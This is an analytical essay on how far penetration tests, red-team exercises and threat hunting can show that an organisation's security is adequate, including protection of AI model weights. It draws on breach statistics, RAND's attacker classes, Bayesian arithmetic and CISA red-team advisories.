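# Can red-team tests and searches for intruders show whether security is adequate when breaches go unnoticed?

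## What evidence is missing when a theft goes unnoticed, and what might replace it?

The most direct evidence about computer security is the record of real break-ins, but an organisation's record includes only the break-ins it has detected. Organisations that hold valuable data make up for this gap in two main ways. They pay people to attack them under agreed rules and see how far the attackers get, and they have analysts search their systems for intruders nobody has noticed.

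Data theft can go unnoticed because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. The owner can still open the file as usual, and the only signs of the theft are indirect, such as an entry in an access log or an unusual burst of outgoing traffic. Logs expire, and some intruders erase them. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report*, an annual summary of the breaches that Google's incident-response firm investigates, describes intruders who cleared system logs and disguised their changes to files. Their victims may know that someone got in but be unable to establish what data was taken.

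Leaving aside what the intruder took, an organisation is always in one of four positions:

| | Nobody has got in | An intruder has got in |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing detected** | Justified quiet | Unnoticed breach |
| **Intrusion "detected"** | False alarm | Known breach |

The two positions in the top row look the same to the organisation. There are no alerts and no ransom note, and every file is where it should be. In either position, the organisation will be tempted to conclude that its security is good enough.

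Judging security by known breaches favours companies that are worse at detecting them. If two companies each suffer ten intrusions in a year, and one detects nine while the other detects one, the second has the better record. The number of known breaches is the total number multiplied by the share detected, so a low count can come from strong defences or poor detection. Experience only partly corrects this error. A company investigates known breaches and makes repairs, so over time it fixes the weaknesses used by attackers who are easy to detect but learns nothing about those used by attackers who go unnoticed.

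Published breach statistics have the same bias. In 52 per cent of the cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the victim found the first evidence. In the rest, the victim learned of the breach from an outside party (34 per cent) or from the attacker (14 per cent). The attacker's share rises to 44 per cent in ransomware cases, because extortionists have to contact the victim to get paid, whereas spies don't need to make contact. The median dwell time, which is the time between an intruder's entry and detection, was 14 days across all cases, but 122 days for both espionage and North Korean operatives working in IT jobs.

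These figures cover only breaches that were detected. An intrusion that nobody found has no recorded dwell time, so it is not included in the median. The share of breaches that organisations detected themselves rose from 43 to 52 per cent in a year, which Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, takes as a sign that organisations see more of what happens on their networks. That may well be right, but because the percentage is a share of detected breaches, it would also rise if outsiders had become worse at spotting them. Kutscher also points out that some intrusions lasted nearly 400 days, while companies commonly keep logs for 90. The median for espionage cases was 122 days, so at least half of them had outlasted a 90-day log by the time they were detected.

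Attacks by the most capable attackers can also stay secret after someone notices them. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, interviewed about thirty experts for a study of how to protect advanced AI models. Many of the national-security specialists among them said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concluded that an analysis based on detected operations "would systematically underestimate" how feasible and frequent advanced attacks are. The specialists' testimony is about disclosure, since somebody must have noticed those attacks for the specialists to know of them. Public statistics leave out both the attacks that victims missed and those that victims or governments kept secret.

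It is hard to say how long such intruders stay hidden. RAND writes that most of them persist for years before discovery, far longer than Mandiant's 122 days. But it cites a 2017 study of zero-days (software flaws that the maker does not know about and has not fixed), and how long a flaw stays secret may differ from how long an intruder stays hidden.

An organisation that wants better evidence than a lack of detected breaches has two options. It can stage a breach, which at least the people staging it will know about, and see whether anyone else notices. Or it can re-examine a period in which it detected no breach and search more thoroughly for signs of one.

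### Tests that look for weaknesses

A **penetration test** is an authorised attempt to find and exploit weaknesses in a defined system within a limited time. NIST, the American standards body, says such a test can show how well a system resists penetration "within specified constraints", including time, resources and skills (quoted in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*). These constraints can be tight. For *Understanding Hackers' Work*, Happe and Cito (2023) interviewed twelve professional testers, almost all from Central Europe, and found that a typical test occupied one or two people for five to ten days. Customers commonly provided a separate test environment, where the testers could break things without harming the business. The defenders did not always know that a test was under way.

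A **red-team exercise** is an authorised simulated attack with a goal, such as reaching a protected asset, that also tests whether defenders notice and respond. NIST's glossary describes it as an attempt to compromise an organisation's "missions or business processes" under realistic conditions, so the target is wider than a single system. The testers whom Happe and Cito interviewed described exercises that were always covert and took teams of three or four people 30 or more days. Secrecy matters because staff in the security operations centre, the team that monitors and responds to an organisation's alerts, would watch more closely than usual if they knew an attack was coming.

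**Adversary emulation** is a red-team exercise that copies the documented behaviour of a particular attacker or class of attacker. The boundary with other red-team exercises is loose in practice, since NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* defines any red team as a group that emulates "a potential adversary". CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, runs assessments of this kind under the name SILENTSHIELD. Its team gives no notice, imitates a nation-state's operations over a long period, and measures how long a real intruder could have stayed on the network. It then works through the findings with the organisation's defenders. The measurement is useful for studying unnoticed breaches because CISA's team knows when it got in, whereas the victim of a real intrusion usually has to reconstruct that date afterwards, if it can.

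Any of these tests can begin with an **assumed breach**, in which the organisation gives the testers access that a real attacker might have gained. The testers then spend their limited time on the later defences, but the test does not show whether an attacker could have gained that access unaided.

Red-teaming here means attacking an organisation's security to test it, which is the older sense of the term. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the colour to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. American Cold War simulations kept the colours, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency began to use red teams to assess the security of classified systems. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the term spread to AI developers, who mostly use it for attempts to make a language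 model produce wrong or harmful output. A company can do many such tests without learning whether an outsider could copy the model.

### Searches that look for intruders

**Threat hunting** is a search by analysts for intruders whom automatic alerts may have missed. NIST's guidance, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *RA-10 Threat Hunting*, distinguishes it from firewalls and intrusion-detection systems, which respond when something triggers them. Under a further NIST requirement, reproduced in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-172 3.11.2e*, hunters look for threats that "evade existing controls". The guidance leaves each organisation to decide how often to hunt.

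A **compromise assessment** is an investigation, at one point in time, of whether an organisation is or has been breached. It differs from hunting mainly in being a single job rather than a capability the organisation maintains, so its finding doesn't cover intruders who arrive after it ends.

A red team that reaches its goal has shown that a route existed, whether or not a real attacker ever used it. Finding an intruder shows that someone did get in, even if analysts don't yet know how. Because the two methods establish different things, a good result from one can't replace a good result from the other. A company may pass a demanding test this month while a thief who broke in last year is still inside, and a company with no intruder in its systems today may just not have attracted one yet.

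The table sorts the methods by the question each can address.

| Method | Could an attacker get in? | Would we notice? | Is someone already inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | For the system in scope | Only if the test is covert | – |
| Red-team exercise | For the chosen goal | Yes, for this attack | – |
| Adversary emulation | For the attacker it copies | Yes, for that attacker's behaviour | – |
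| Threat hunting | – | Indirectly: a find means that alerts failed | Where the analysts look |
| Compromise assessment | – | Indirectly, in the same way | Up to the date of the assessment |

Staged attacks can help most with the middle column. An organisation cannot tell from its own records what share of real intrusions it detects, because the records don't include the ones it missed. In an exercise, the testers know what they did, so someone can compare their notes with the defenders' alerts. How much one such comparison should change anyone's opinion depends on how hard the testers tried and how likely they were to succeed.

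None of the five methods can measure how often real attackers try or how much damage a theft would do. RAND's estimates of whether an attack would work refer to a single operation, and RAND warns that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If an attempt works one time in ten, twenty independent attempts have about an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. A red team makes only one or a few attempts, on a date the organisation has chosen. Testers who reach a file show that it can be reached, but the damage would depend on what a thief did with it.

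### Model weights and RAND's two scales

A theft could cause very large losses for the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Their central asset is the **model weights**, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief avoids that expense, pays only for the computers to run the copy, and can use it without the owner's restrictions or monitoring. The training cost is a poor measure of the owner's loss, though, because the owner still has the model.

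The weight files run to terabytes, which RAND thinks makes copying them easier to monitor or prevent. RAND counts one leak, or arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. These cases offer little reassurance that other thefts would be detected, because the copies appeared publicly online, and a government that wanted the weights for its own use would have no reason to post them.

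Any judgement that security is adequate needs an attacker in view. RAND sorts attackers by **operational capacity**, in five classes from OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report on protecting research know-how, reprint the definitions. Each class has a rough ceiling:

| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
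|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4: standard operations of leading state institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
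| OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The figures for OC3 do not fit a disgruntled employee, who has far less money and skill than a syndicate but already has inside access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put both in OC3 because defending against either takes a similar investment. Attackers at OC4 and OC5 can also use state powers, such as legal cover and the interception of communications.

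The companion scale runs from SL1 to SL5. Each **security level** is the protection needed to stop the attacker class of the same number, so an SL3 system can probably withstand crime syndicates and insiders. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations, but RAND defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet build an SL5 system. For each level, it also lists a benchmark set of measures, including security tests.

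The levels are thus defined by how an attack would end, but a company that wants to reach one has to work from the list of measures. The expectation that those measures would produce that outcome rests largely on the judgement of experts RAND consulted, informed by documented attacks. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others said no system could ever seriously obstruct an OC5 operation.

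## How much should a test result change an estimate of security?

A red team that reaches its goal has proved that there is a way in. Failure proves much less, because the defences may have held, or the testers may have run out of time or overlooked a route that someone else would have found.

The US military ran into this problem in the 1970s, when it had "tiger teams" of friendly specialists test the security of its own computers. The Air Force had one by about 1974, though Majumdar and colleagues place such teams in the 1990s. It was looking for security problems in Multics, a system that many people could use at once. The Air Force wanted users with different clearances to share Multics without reaching data they weren't cleared to see.

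The usual practice, which became known as "penetrate and patch", was to find holes, repair them and look again. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* (1994) reports that in most cases the task was unending. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the Air Force, argued for designing security in from the start instead of repairing known faults one by one. Later critics stressed that an attacker needs only one hole, while a defender has to close them all. A tiger team that gives up has therefore shown only that it didn't find one. The critics proposed a "security kernel" instead, a core of software small enough to check completely.

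Whether patching works depends largely on **sensitivity**, the probability that a test or search finds a weakness or intruder that is present. Suppose testers find eight flaws and the company repairs them all. If the testers find 80 per cent of the flaws present, there were about ten, and about two remain. If they find 10 per cent, there were about eighty, and about 72 remain. The company gets the same list in both cases. Iannacone and Bridges (2019), surveying security metrics in *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities*, make the related complaint that penetration testing yields specific lists of weaknesses, which help with repairs but don't measure how secure the system is.

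### Why no observation proves a system secure

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues that a break-in shows a system was not secure, but a period without one can't show that it is. To call a system secure is to say that it will avoid certain bad outcomes, which is partly a claim about the future, and a break-in may still happen. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, had used a six-character lower-case password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That record doesn't prove the password safe or refute a warning that somebody will eventually guess it.

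One successful attack refutes the claim that a set of measures is enough to keep attackers out. But no observation can refute the claim that a system is insecure without a particular measure. Someone would have to produce a system that lacks the measure and is secure, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. Herley concludes that lists of recommended measures can only grow, since a new attack is a reason to add a measure but no observation is a reason to remove one.

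The weaker claim that "this measure improves security" is not much easier to disprove. If companies with and without the measure suffer equally often, its supporters can reply that it may be a backstop, like lifeboats on a ship that hasn't sunk, that attackers may have taken an easier route for now, or that the attack may be too rare for a difference to show. Herley's partial answer is to state in advance the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. A condition such as "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too flexible, because anyone can say afterwards that the attacker wasn't motivated enough.

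RAND's attacker classes make security claims easier to test because they specify people, time and money. A team with OC3 resources could refute a claim that a system withstands OC3 attacks. A claim that a system has reached SL5 is much harder to refute, because SL5 requires it to withstand only most OC5 operations, so one successful attack wouldn't disprove the claim.

Herley's argument also assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it occurs. This assumption fails when theft goes unnoticed, but staged attacks can still correct a mistaken belief that a system is secure, because the testers know whether they got in. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends developing security claims through counterexamples like these successful attacks, as Karl Popper thought scientific theories should develop. But a red team that doesn't get in supplies no counterexample, and Popper's approach doesn't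 quantify how much reassurance to take from its failure.

### What a clean result is worth

Bayes' rule does give a figure, if someone supplies two inputs. One is the prior, *p*, which is the probability before the test that the defences are inadequate against a particular attacker. The other is the test's sensitivity, *s*, here the probability that it exposes defences that are inadequate. Assume for now that there are no false alarms, so that adequate defences always pass. After a clean result,

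P(inadequate | clean) = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)]

The numerator is the probability that the defences are inadequate and the test missed it. The denominator adds to this the probability that the defences are adequate and the result was clean.

The numbers here are made up for illustration. The first example is a test of defences against ordinary criminals, with a prior probability of 20 per cent that the defences are inadequate and a test sensitivity of 80 per cent. Of 100 such companies, 20 have inadequate defences. The test exposes 16 of them and misses four, and the 80 adequate companies all pass. That makes 84 clean results, four of them wrong, so a clean result lowers the chance of inadequate defences from 20 per cent to about 5 per cent.

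Now suppose the attacker is one of the most capable states. The prior is 80 per cent, and the sensitivity is only 10 per cent because few testers can do what such a state can. Of 100 companies, 80 have inadequate defences, and the test exposes eight of them and misses 72. The 20 companies with adequate defences also pass, so 72 of the 92 clean results are wrong. A clean result therefore lowers the chance of inadequate defences only from 80 per cent to about 78 per cent.

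Both inputs changed between these examples. Varying them separately gives the following chances of inadequate defences after a clean result:

| Chance before the test | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 18% |
| 80% | 44% | 78% |

A clean result multiplies the odds that defences are inadequate by 1 − *s*, where *s* is the test's sensitivity, whatever the prior odds. At a sensitivity of 80 per cent it divides the odds by five, and at 10 per cent it reduces them by a tenth. The same exercise can have high sensitivity for one attacker and low sensitivity for another, because a team that is very good at finding what criminals would find may be poor at finding what a state would. A red team's failure to reach the model weights could therefore be strong evidence of security against criminals but almost no evidence of security against a state.

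The same formula applies to a clean compromise assessment, where *p* is now the chance that an intruder is present. Suppose that chance is 10 per cent before the assessment. A clean result lowers it to about 5 per cent if the assessment would find half of such intruders, but only to about 9 per cent if it would find one in ten.

Assuming no false alarms overstates what a failure shows when the exercise gives the testers a head start. In an assumed breach, the testers may reach the target only because they were given access that the real attacker could never have gained. They have still found a weakness in the later defences, but the defences as a whole may be adequate. If 30 per cent of adequate companies also fail such a test, then in the first example a failure raises the chance of inadequate defences from 20 to only 40 per cent, and a clean result lowers it to about 7 per cent.

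Ligo, Kott and Linkov (2021), in *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent*, describe an approach that uses experts' estimates as the prior and updates them with measurements. They warn that overconfidence and anchoring can make the estimates wildly inaccurate. Sensitivity is arguably harder to obtain than the prior, because measuring it properly would require a set of systems whose true state is already known.

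Software testing has come closer than red-teaming to showing that its tests can find the flaws they look for. *The HACMS program*, an article about using mathematical proof to eliminate exploitable bugs, describes how the computer scientist John Regehr stress-tested compilers, the programs that turn source code into instructions a machine can run. By 2011 his tool had found 325 bugs in C compilers. One of these compilers, CompCert, came with a proof that much of it was correct. The tool found bugs in an unproved part of CompCert and in its model of the hardware, but after six years of processor time it had found none of the middle-stage bugs that turned up in every other compiler it tested. Finding none is evidence of their absence because the tool had already shown that it could find such bugs. A red team can offer similar assurance only if it has a record of breaking into comparable systems,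 preferably ones whose owners thought them secure.

Without such a record, a clean result is also evidence about the testers. Suppose a company thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its defences are inadequate against a state. It thinks its testers are equally likely to be strong, with a sensitivity of 80 per cent, or weak, with a sensitivity of 10 per cent. A clean result then lowers the chance that the defences are inadequate to about 69 per cent. It also raises the chance that the testers are weak from 50 to 72 per cent, and this rise would be larger if the company had doubted its defences more to begin with.

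### What repetition buys

Several clean tests are stronger evidence than one, but even ten can't rule out a substantial chance of a breach. Suppose each attack has the same unknown probability *q* of succeeding, independently of the others. The probability that ten attacks in a row fail is (1 − *q*)<sup>10</sup>, which is 5 per cent when *q* is about 26 per cent. At the conventional 95 per cent confidence level, ten failed attacks therefore rule out success rates above about 26 per cent, but not lower ones. An attacker who succeeded 26 per cent of the time would have a better than even chance of getting in within three attempts.

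| Failed attacks in a row | Highest success rate not ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

The Bayesian version is no more encouraging about states. With an illustrative prior of 80 per cent that defences are inadequate, and a 10 per cent chance that each test would reveal it if they were, ten independent clean tests lower the probability of inadequate defences to about 58 per cent. Lowering it to 5 per cent would take more than forty.

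Independence is hard to achieve. A team that returns each year with the same methods will probably overlook the same routes again. In the extreme case, where all ten tests share one blind spot, they provide no more evidence than one test, and the chance stays at 78 per cent. The dozens of things a team tries within a single exercise have the same problem. Hiring different teams helps, but it helps less if they all trained on the same courses and read the same reports. The system also changes between tests, partly because the company repairs what the last team found, so the ten annual results are for somewhat different systems.

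Most organisations run far fewer than ten tests. Ligo and colleagues say that red-team exercises and penetration tests are typically one-off, because they are expensive and because testers on live systems have to avoid disrupting critical functions. They point out that one-off exercises don't permit statistical inference about outcomes, and that the results depend heavily on the testers' skill.

Researchers have occasionally run the repeated trials that companies lack. *Conference Report*, an account of a 1996 meeting on computer assurance, describes a study from Chalmers University in Sweden in which researchers, lacking data on real attackers, asked students to breach a system and recorded how long it took. The times appeared to follow an exponential distribution with a mean of four hours. Under that distribution, only about 5 per cent of attempts would last twelve hours without a breach.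 If similar students then spent twelve hours on another system without breaching it, there would be good reason to think the second system was harder to breach, at least for students.

The attempts also have to resemble those of the attacker who matters. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), a review of research on which defences work, discusses a study of Cyber Essentials, the British government's scheme for basic security. The study used four invented companies and 200 software flaws drawn at random from a list of about ten thousand. Of these, 137 could have affected the companies, and the scheme's measures fully or partly dealt with 98.5 per cent of them. According to the review, real protection is likely to be well below that, partly because the study assumed prompt patching and partly because attackers pick the flaws that give the best return for their effort. Only about 5 per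 cent of flaws are ever used in real attacks. Even a precise estimate from a large random sample can therefore overstate protection against real attackers.

### When the information is worth buying

A test may be worth its price even if it can't establish that a system is secure. Economists have modelled a defender who doesn't know where the weakest link is and can either spend on defences straight away or first pay for information from a penetration test. The model is a game against nature over a fixed number of rounds. In it, a defender who has started testing does best to continue until the system reaches a secure state, and testing almost always increases the security gained per dollar.

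The advice to keep going until the system is secure is hard to follow outside the model, because a defender with a low-sensitivity test can't tell when to stop. But paying for information before investing can still make sense, and a simple example shows when.

Suppose extra defences cost $1 million, and that without them a company whose defences are inadequate will certainly suffer a theft costing $10 million. In the criminal example, with a prior of 20 per cent, the expected loss is $2 million, so a company that can't test should buy the defences. Now suppose the company can buy a test with a sensitivity of 80 per cent for $100,000. The test finds a weakness 16 per cent of the time, and the company then buys the defences. Otherwise it goes without them and accepts the remaining risk. On average it pays $100,000 for the test, $160,000 for defences and $400,000 in thefts. The total is $660,000,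 which is $340,000 less than buying the defences without testing.

With the same costs and the figures for a top state, the expected loss after a clean result is still $7.8 million. The company should buy the defences whatever the testers find, so a clean result doesn't change its decision. The test could still pay for itself if the testers found a hole, because the company would then know where to spend the money. Against the strongest attackers, testing is therefore useful for the holes it finds, and a company that commissions a test in the hope of a clean result has probably wasted its money.

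### Do good scores predict fewer breaches?

Experience could in principle settle what we can only guess from theory. If companies that did well in tests went on to suffer fewer breaches, that would be evidence that test results predict breaches, whatever anyone thought of the testers.

*SoK*, a survey of research on cyber harm (Woods and Böhme, 2021), shows that simple comparisons can misleadingly link higher security spending, or even applying updates, to more compromises. Once researchers account for how exposed an organisation is and how much attackers want to get in, indicators of security do help to explain who suffers compromises, especially when a study combines several of them.

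Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, found the misleading pattern in an official survey of Israeli companies. Companies with more precautions reported more incidents, because many buy security after an attack and because attractive targets need more protection and get attacked more. To separate cause from effect, the researchers took 993 companies that knew of a 2017 government security directive and compared those that said they had fully implemented it with the rest. They reasoned that the compliant companies had probably adopted their precautions before the period in which the survey counted incidents. On this analysis, six basic precautions reduced the chance of an incident from 80 to 42 per cent among the companies most at risk.

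That is fairly good evidence that precautions work, although the method works only if the directive affected incidents through the precautions alone. Companies careful enough to follow a government document of more than 140 pages may also be better at noticing attacks. If so, they would report more of them, and the study would understate the precautions' benefit.

Evidence about scores comes mostly from the insurance and security industries. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* reviews 18 studies, eleven of them from industry, that compare organisations' defences with incidents or losses. In one, by the ratings firm BitSight and the insurance broker Marsh, BitSight's overall score was the best predictor of insurance claims, followed by how quickly a company installed security updates. But BitSight sells the score, and according to the review, companies are unlikely to publish studies in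 which their own products fail. Size can also explain more than measured security does. In a study of web-hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains they managed explained 71 per cent of the variation in abuse of their networks, and dozens of security indicators explained only another 3 per cent.

More recent insurance data bear more directly on testing. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) compares companies' self-assessments with their insurance claims. Companies that regularly held tabletop exercises and breach drills were 13 per cent less likely to suffer a material cyber event. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025), a summary of the same research, adds that companies that ran tabletop exercises and red-team tests consistently had better outcomes. Marsh suggests that planning for incidents encourages other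 good habits, but well-run companies may also be more likely to hold exercises.

These figures compare companies that hold exercises with companies that don't. Showing how much a clean result is worth would instead require comparing companies that passed with companies that failed. Insurers would profit from knowing this, since they could charge safer customers less. Yet *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) reports that insurers still struggle to tell customers apart by cyber risk, partly because they see so little of what happens inside those companies.

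All these studies also count only breaches that someone noticed. The Israeli survey asked whether companies had "to handle" an attack in the past year, so it leaves out any attack a company didn't know about.

Insurance claims leave out even more breaches, because a policyholder can claim only for a loss it knows about. In the claims data, a company that doesn't notice a theft counts as one whose security worked. A score that predicts claims may therefore predict the risk of extortion well but the risk of espionage poorly.

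## What have published red-team exercises found?

Red-team exercises, unlike breach records and insurance claims, don't depend on a victim noticing the intrusion. Most organisations keep the results private, but the US government has published a few.

An early example is Eligible Receiver 97, a surprise exercise the US military held in June 1997. A National Security Agency team played hackers working for a hostile state and attacked Defense Department networks using only publicly available tools. The team got into many of the networks, and few of their operators noticed. The restriction on tools makes the result more worrying, because a team free to use the agency's own tools could presumably have done at least as well.

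Much of the record of that exercise stayed classified for years. CISA's tests are far better documented. Four of its advisories, published between February 2023 and August 2026, describe tests of five unnamed organisations. In each test, a few of the organisation's staff, whom CISA calls trusted agents, know about the test and act as go-betweens, but the security operations centre is not told.

### A mature organisation that noticed nothing

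In 2022 a large operator of critical infrastructure, with sites across the United States, asked CISA to test its security. CISA (2023) credits the organisation with a "mature cyber posture". The test lasted three months and had two phases. In the first, CISA's team tried to reach two specialised servers, chosen by the trusted agents, without being noticed. In the second, it tried to provoke a response from the defenders.

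The team wrote to seven employees and tricked two of them into giving it a foothold. From there it spread across several sites and took over workstations connected to both servers, but it reached neither. Logging in to one required a second proof of identity that the team didn't have. The team had a plan for reaching the other that it thought would work, but the phase ended before it could try.

The organisation passed if judged by the servers alone, but the team still had ideas to try when its three months ran out, and a real attacker wouldn't have had to stop then. The defenders never noticed the team, even in the second phase, when it was trying to provoke a reaction.

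The second phase is more informative about the defenders than the first. A skilled team's success at hiding may only show how skilled it is, but defenders who miss a team that wants to be noticed have little reason to think they would catch one that doesn't. This is one of the few results that carry over from a moderately capable attacker to a stronger one.

### Five months inside a federal agency

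CISA can test the networks of civilian federal agencies without being invited. In early 2023 it began a SILENTSHIELD assessment of a large agency without notice. According to CISA, the assessment took about eight months, the last three of them spent working with the agency's staff. After meeting its first objectives, the team stopped imitating a sophisticated state attacker and used a wider range of methods, often cruder ones, that might attract attention. It left the system logs in place so that the defenders could later reconstruct what it had done.

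The tested agency did not stop CISA's red team. In five months it never asked whether suspicious activity was part of a test, and it didn't appear to be investigating. CISA then told the agency's security operations centre what was happening. The dwell time was therefore at least five months, and could have been longer if CISA had not intervened. Mandiant's median for espionage is 122 days.

The agency got one early warning. The team had entered part of the network through a known flaw in a public web server, unpatched for three months, and promptly told the trusted agents. The agency then took more than two weeks to install the available patch. Code for exploiting the flaw became public about two weeks after the team got in, so the agency may well still have been exposed when the attack became easy to copy. CISA also found that an unknown third party had exploited the flaw, though the advisory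 doesn't make clear where.

Installing the patch fixed the vulnerability but didn't remove the red team, which was already inside and kept its access for months. The agency didn't examine the affected servers thoroughly. CISA says that doing so would have revealed traces of the intrusion and should have led to a full response. An internal report documented the initial break-in but focused on the vulnerable servers and didn't consider how far an intruder could have gone from there.

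The advisory explains that the defenders did poorly because they were used to catching their own internal red team, which worked in particular ways. A team that worked differently evaded nearly all of their detection rules. This matters for any organisation with a good test record, because the defenders' successes in internal exercises had presumably looked like evidence of good detection, when much of that success came from familiarity with how their colleagues worked.

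The team also found that the agency's network had trusted connections to partner organisations, and used them to get into one of those organisations. CISA says ordinary assessments rarely examine such routes, partly because of who owns the networks and what the legal agreements permit. A clean result from an ordinary test is therefore usually not evidence that these routes are secure.

During the last three months of the exercise, CISA withheld the names of the machines and files involved so that the defenders had to find them. The defenders got faster at responding to known methods and used new detection rules to find activity they had previously missed. Their agency also removed more than 30 per cent of its service accounts (accounts used by software) after deciding that it didn't need them. The agency had practised against an opponent other than its usual one, but it is hard to say how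 much of the improvement would hold up against a new team using new methods.

### Access left behind by an earlier assessment

CISA (2024) announced the results of another test in November 2024, which a critical infrastructure organisation had requested. The test lasted about three months, and the team started with no inside knowledge. The team first wrote to 13 employees, and one ran what it sent, but a technical control it hadn't known about kept the team out.

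The team then found that someone had already left a way in. CISA's full advisory, *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, traces it to a third party's earlier security assessment. The organisation's defenders hadn't known it was there, and thought it was probably left over from a programme under which outsiders look for flaws and report them. Anyone else who found it could have used it as the red team did, so the earlier security work had probably made the organisation easier to attack.

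However, the defenders had already found and reported a related flaw in the same server. Their leaders had given the repair low priority because they misjudged how likely an attack was and how much damage it could do. The exercise's contribution was to show that the flaw led to full control of the network's accounts and access to several sensitive business systems.

Detection is harder to judge in this test than in the two earlier ones, because CISA formally notified the organisation of a security hole it considered too dangerous to leave open. The defenders then began hunting for intruders and found much of the red team's activity in one part of the network. A week later they declared an incident. Over several weeks they reduced the team's access to four machines and delayed it from reaching many sensitive systems, though it still reached some of them.

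This was a reasonable response to a tip-off, and real victims often get tip-offs too. But the exercise can't show when, or whether, the defenders would have noticed on their own. The same problem arose to a lesser degree at the federal agency, where the team also reported the hole it had used. Testers can't responsibly leave a hole open to criminals to get a cleaner measurement, so the worst weaknesses they find are the most likely to compromise the test.

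Eventually the team and the trusted agents agreed that the defenders would stop blocking the team and only report what they saw. The rest of the exercise therefore shows what the team could do when the defenders let it continue. This may have been a sensible use of the remaining weeks, since the test would otherwise have ended early, but anyone using the result to judge whether a real attacker would have succeeded needs to know when the defenders stopped blocking.

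In one case, the defenders noticed someone using a powerful credential at unusual times and for unusually long sessions, and traced this to a server that managed other machines. CISA says that in a real attack the organisation would have had to shut that server down, with serious effects on its business. The exercise avoided this because a trusted agent could confirm that the intruder was the red team.

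### The same red team at two organisations

None of these tests shows how much the outcome depended on the testers and how much on the defenders. CISA's advisory of August 2026, "A Tale of Two SOCs" (security operations centres), comes closest to separating the two. CISA tested two organisations at the same time, "using similar tradecraft" (CISA, quoted in The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing*, 2026). Organisation A provides government services and facilities, and Organisation B is a water utility.

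| | Organisation A | Organisation B |
|---|---|---|
| **First foothold** | Four workstations, through phishing emails from an internal address | Three workstations, through targeted phishing emails |
| **Response to the first alerts** | None that was effective | Workstations isolated after 2, 10 and 20 minutes |
| **Starting point for the rest of the test** | The foothold the team had won | Equivalent access, provided by the trusted agents |
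| **What the team reached** | Full control of network accounts, sensitive systems, cloud services | The same |
| **Later detection** | None | One machine isolated near the industrial controls; some cloud activity flagged late |

At Organisation A, CISA's red team read the security staff's email to see whether anyone had noticed the intrusion, and nobody had. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, writes that the organisation learned of the intrusion only when CISA told it afterwards.

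Its software had generated low- and medium-severity alerts about the team's activity, and the team watched them reach the security operations centre and go unanswered (Starks, *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, 2026). At Organisation B, the three alerts that led to action were also of medium severity (eWeek, *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). The tools at both organisations therefore detected some of the activity and rated it similarly, but only Organisation B's staff acted on the alerts.

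CISA's explanation is mostly about organisation. Normal business at A produced thousands of false alarms, many rated more severe than the real alerts, so an analyst who started with the most severe would have reached the real ones late or never. A also had several security operations centres that couldn't see each other's alerts. Its analysts had little authority to act and no procedure for escalating a case. They did look at one real alert, but couldn't work out who owned the machine and marked the alert as false. Geller (2026), in *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results*, also lists a sprawl of different technologies among the problems.

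WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) credits B's success to staff who knew what normal activity looked like and had the power to act quickly, rather than to a bigger budget. WaterISAC shares security information among water utilities, many of them small, so it has an interest in that message. The article gives no budget figures, but its explanation fits what happened at A, where more tools and teams seem to have made matters worse.

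Paganini goes further and attributes the different outcomes entirely to detection and response. The comparison can't support that. The phishing emails at A came from one of the organisation's own addresses, which would have made them more convincing to employees and perhaps less likely to be flagged by software. The two organisations do different work and run different systems. B's later successes are weaker evidence because its defenders had already dealt with three break-ins and had good reason to watch more closely. With only one organisation on each side, nobody can tell how much each difference mattered.

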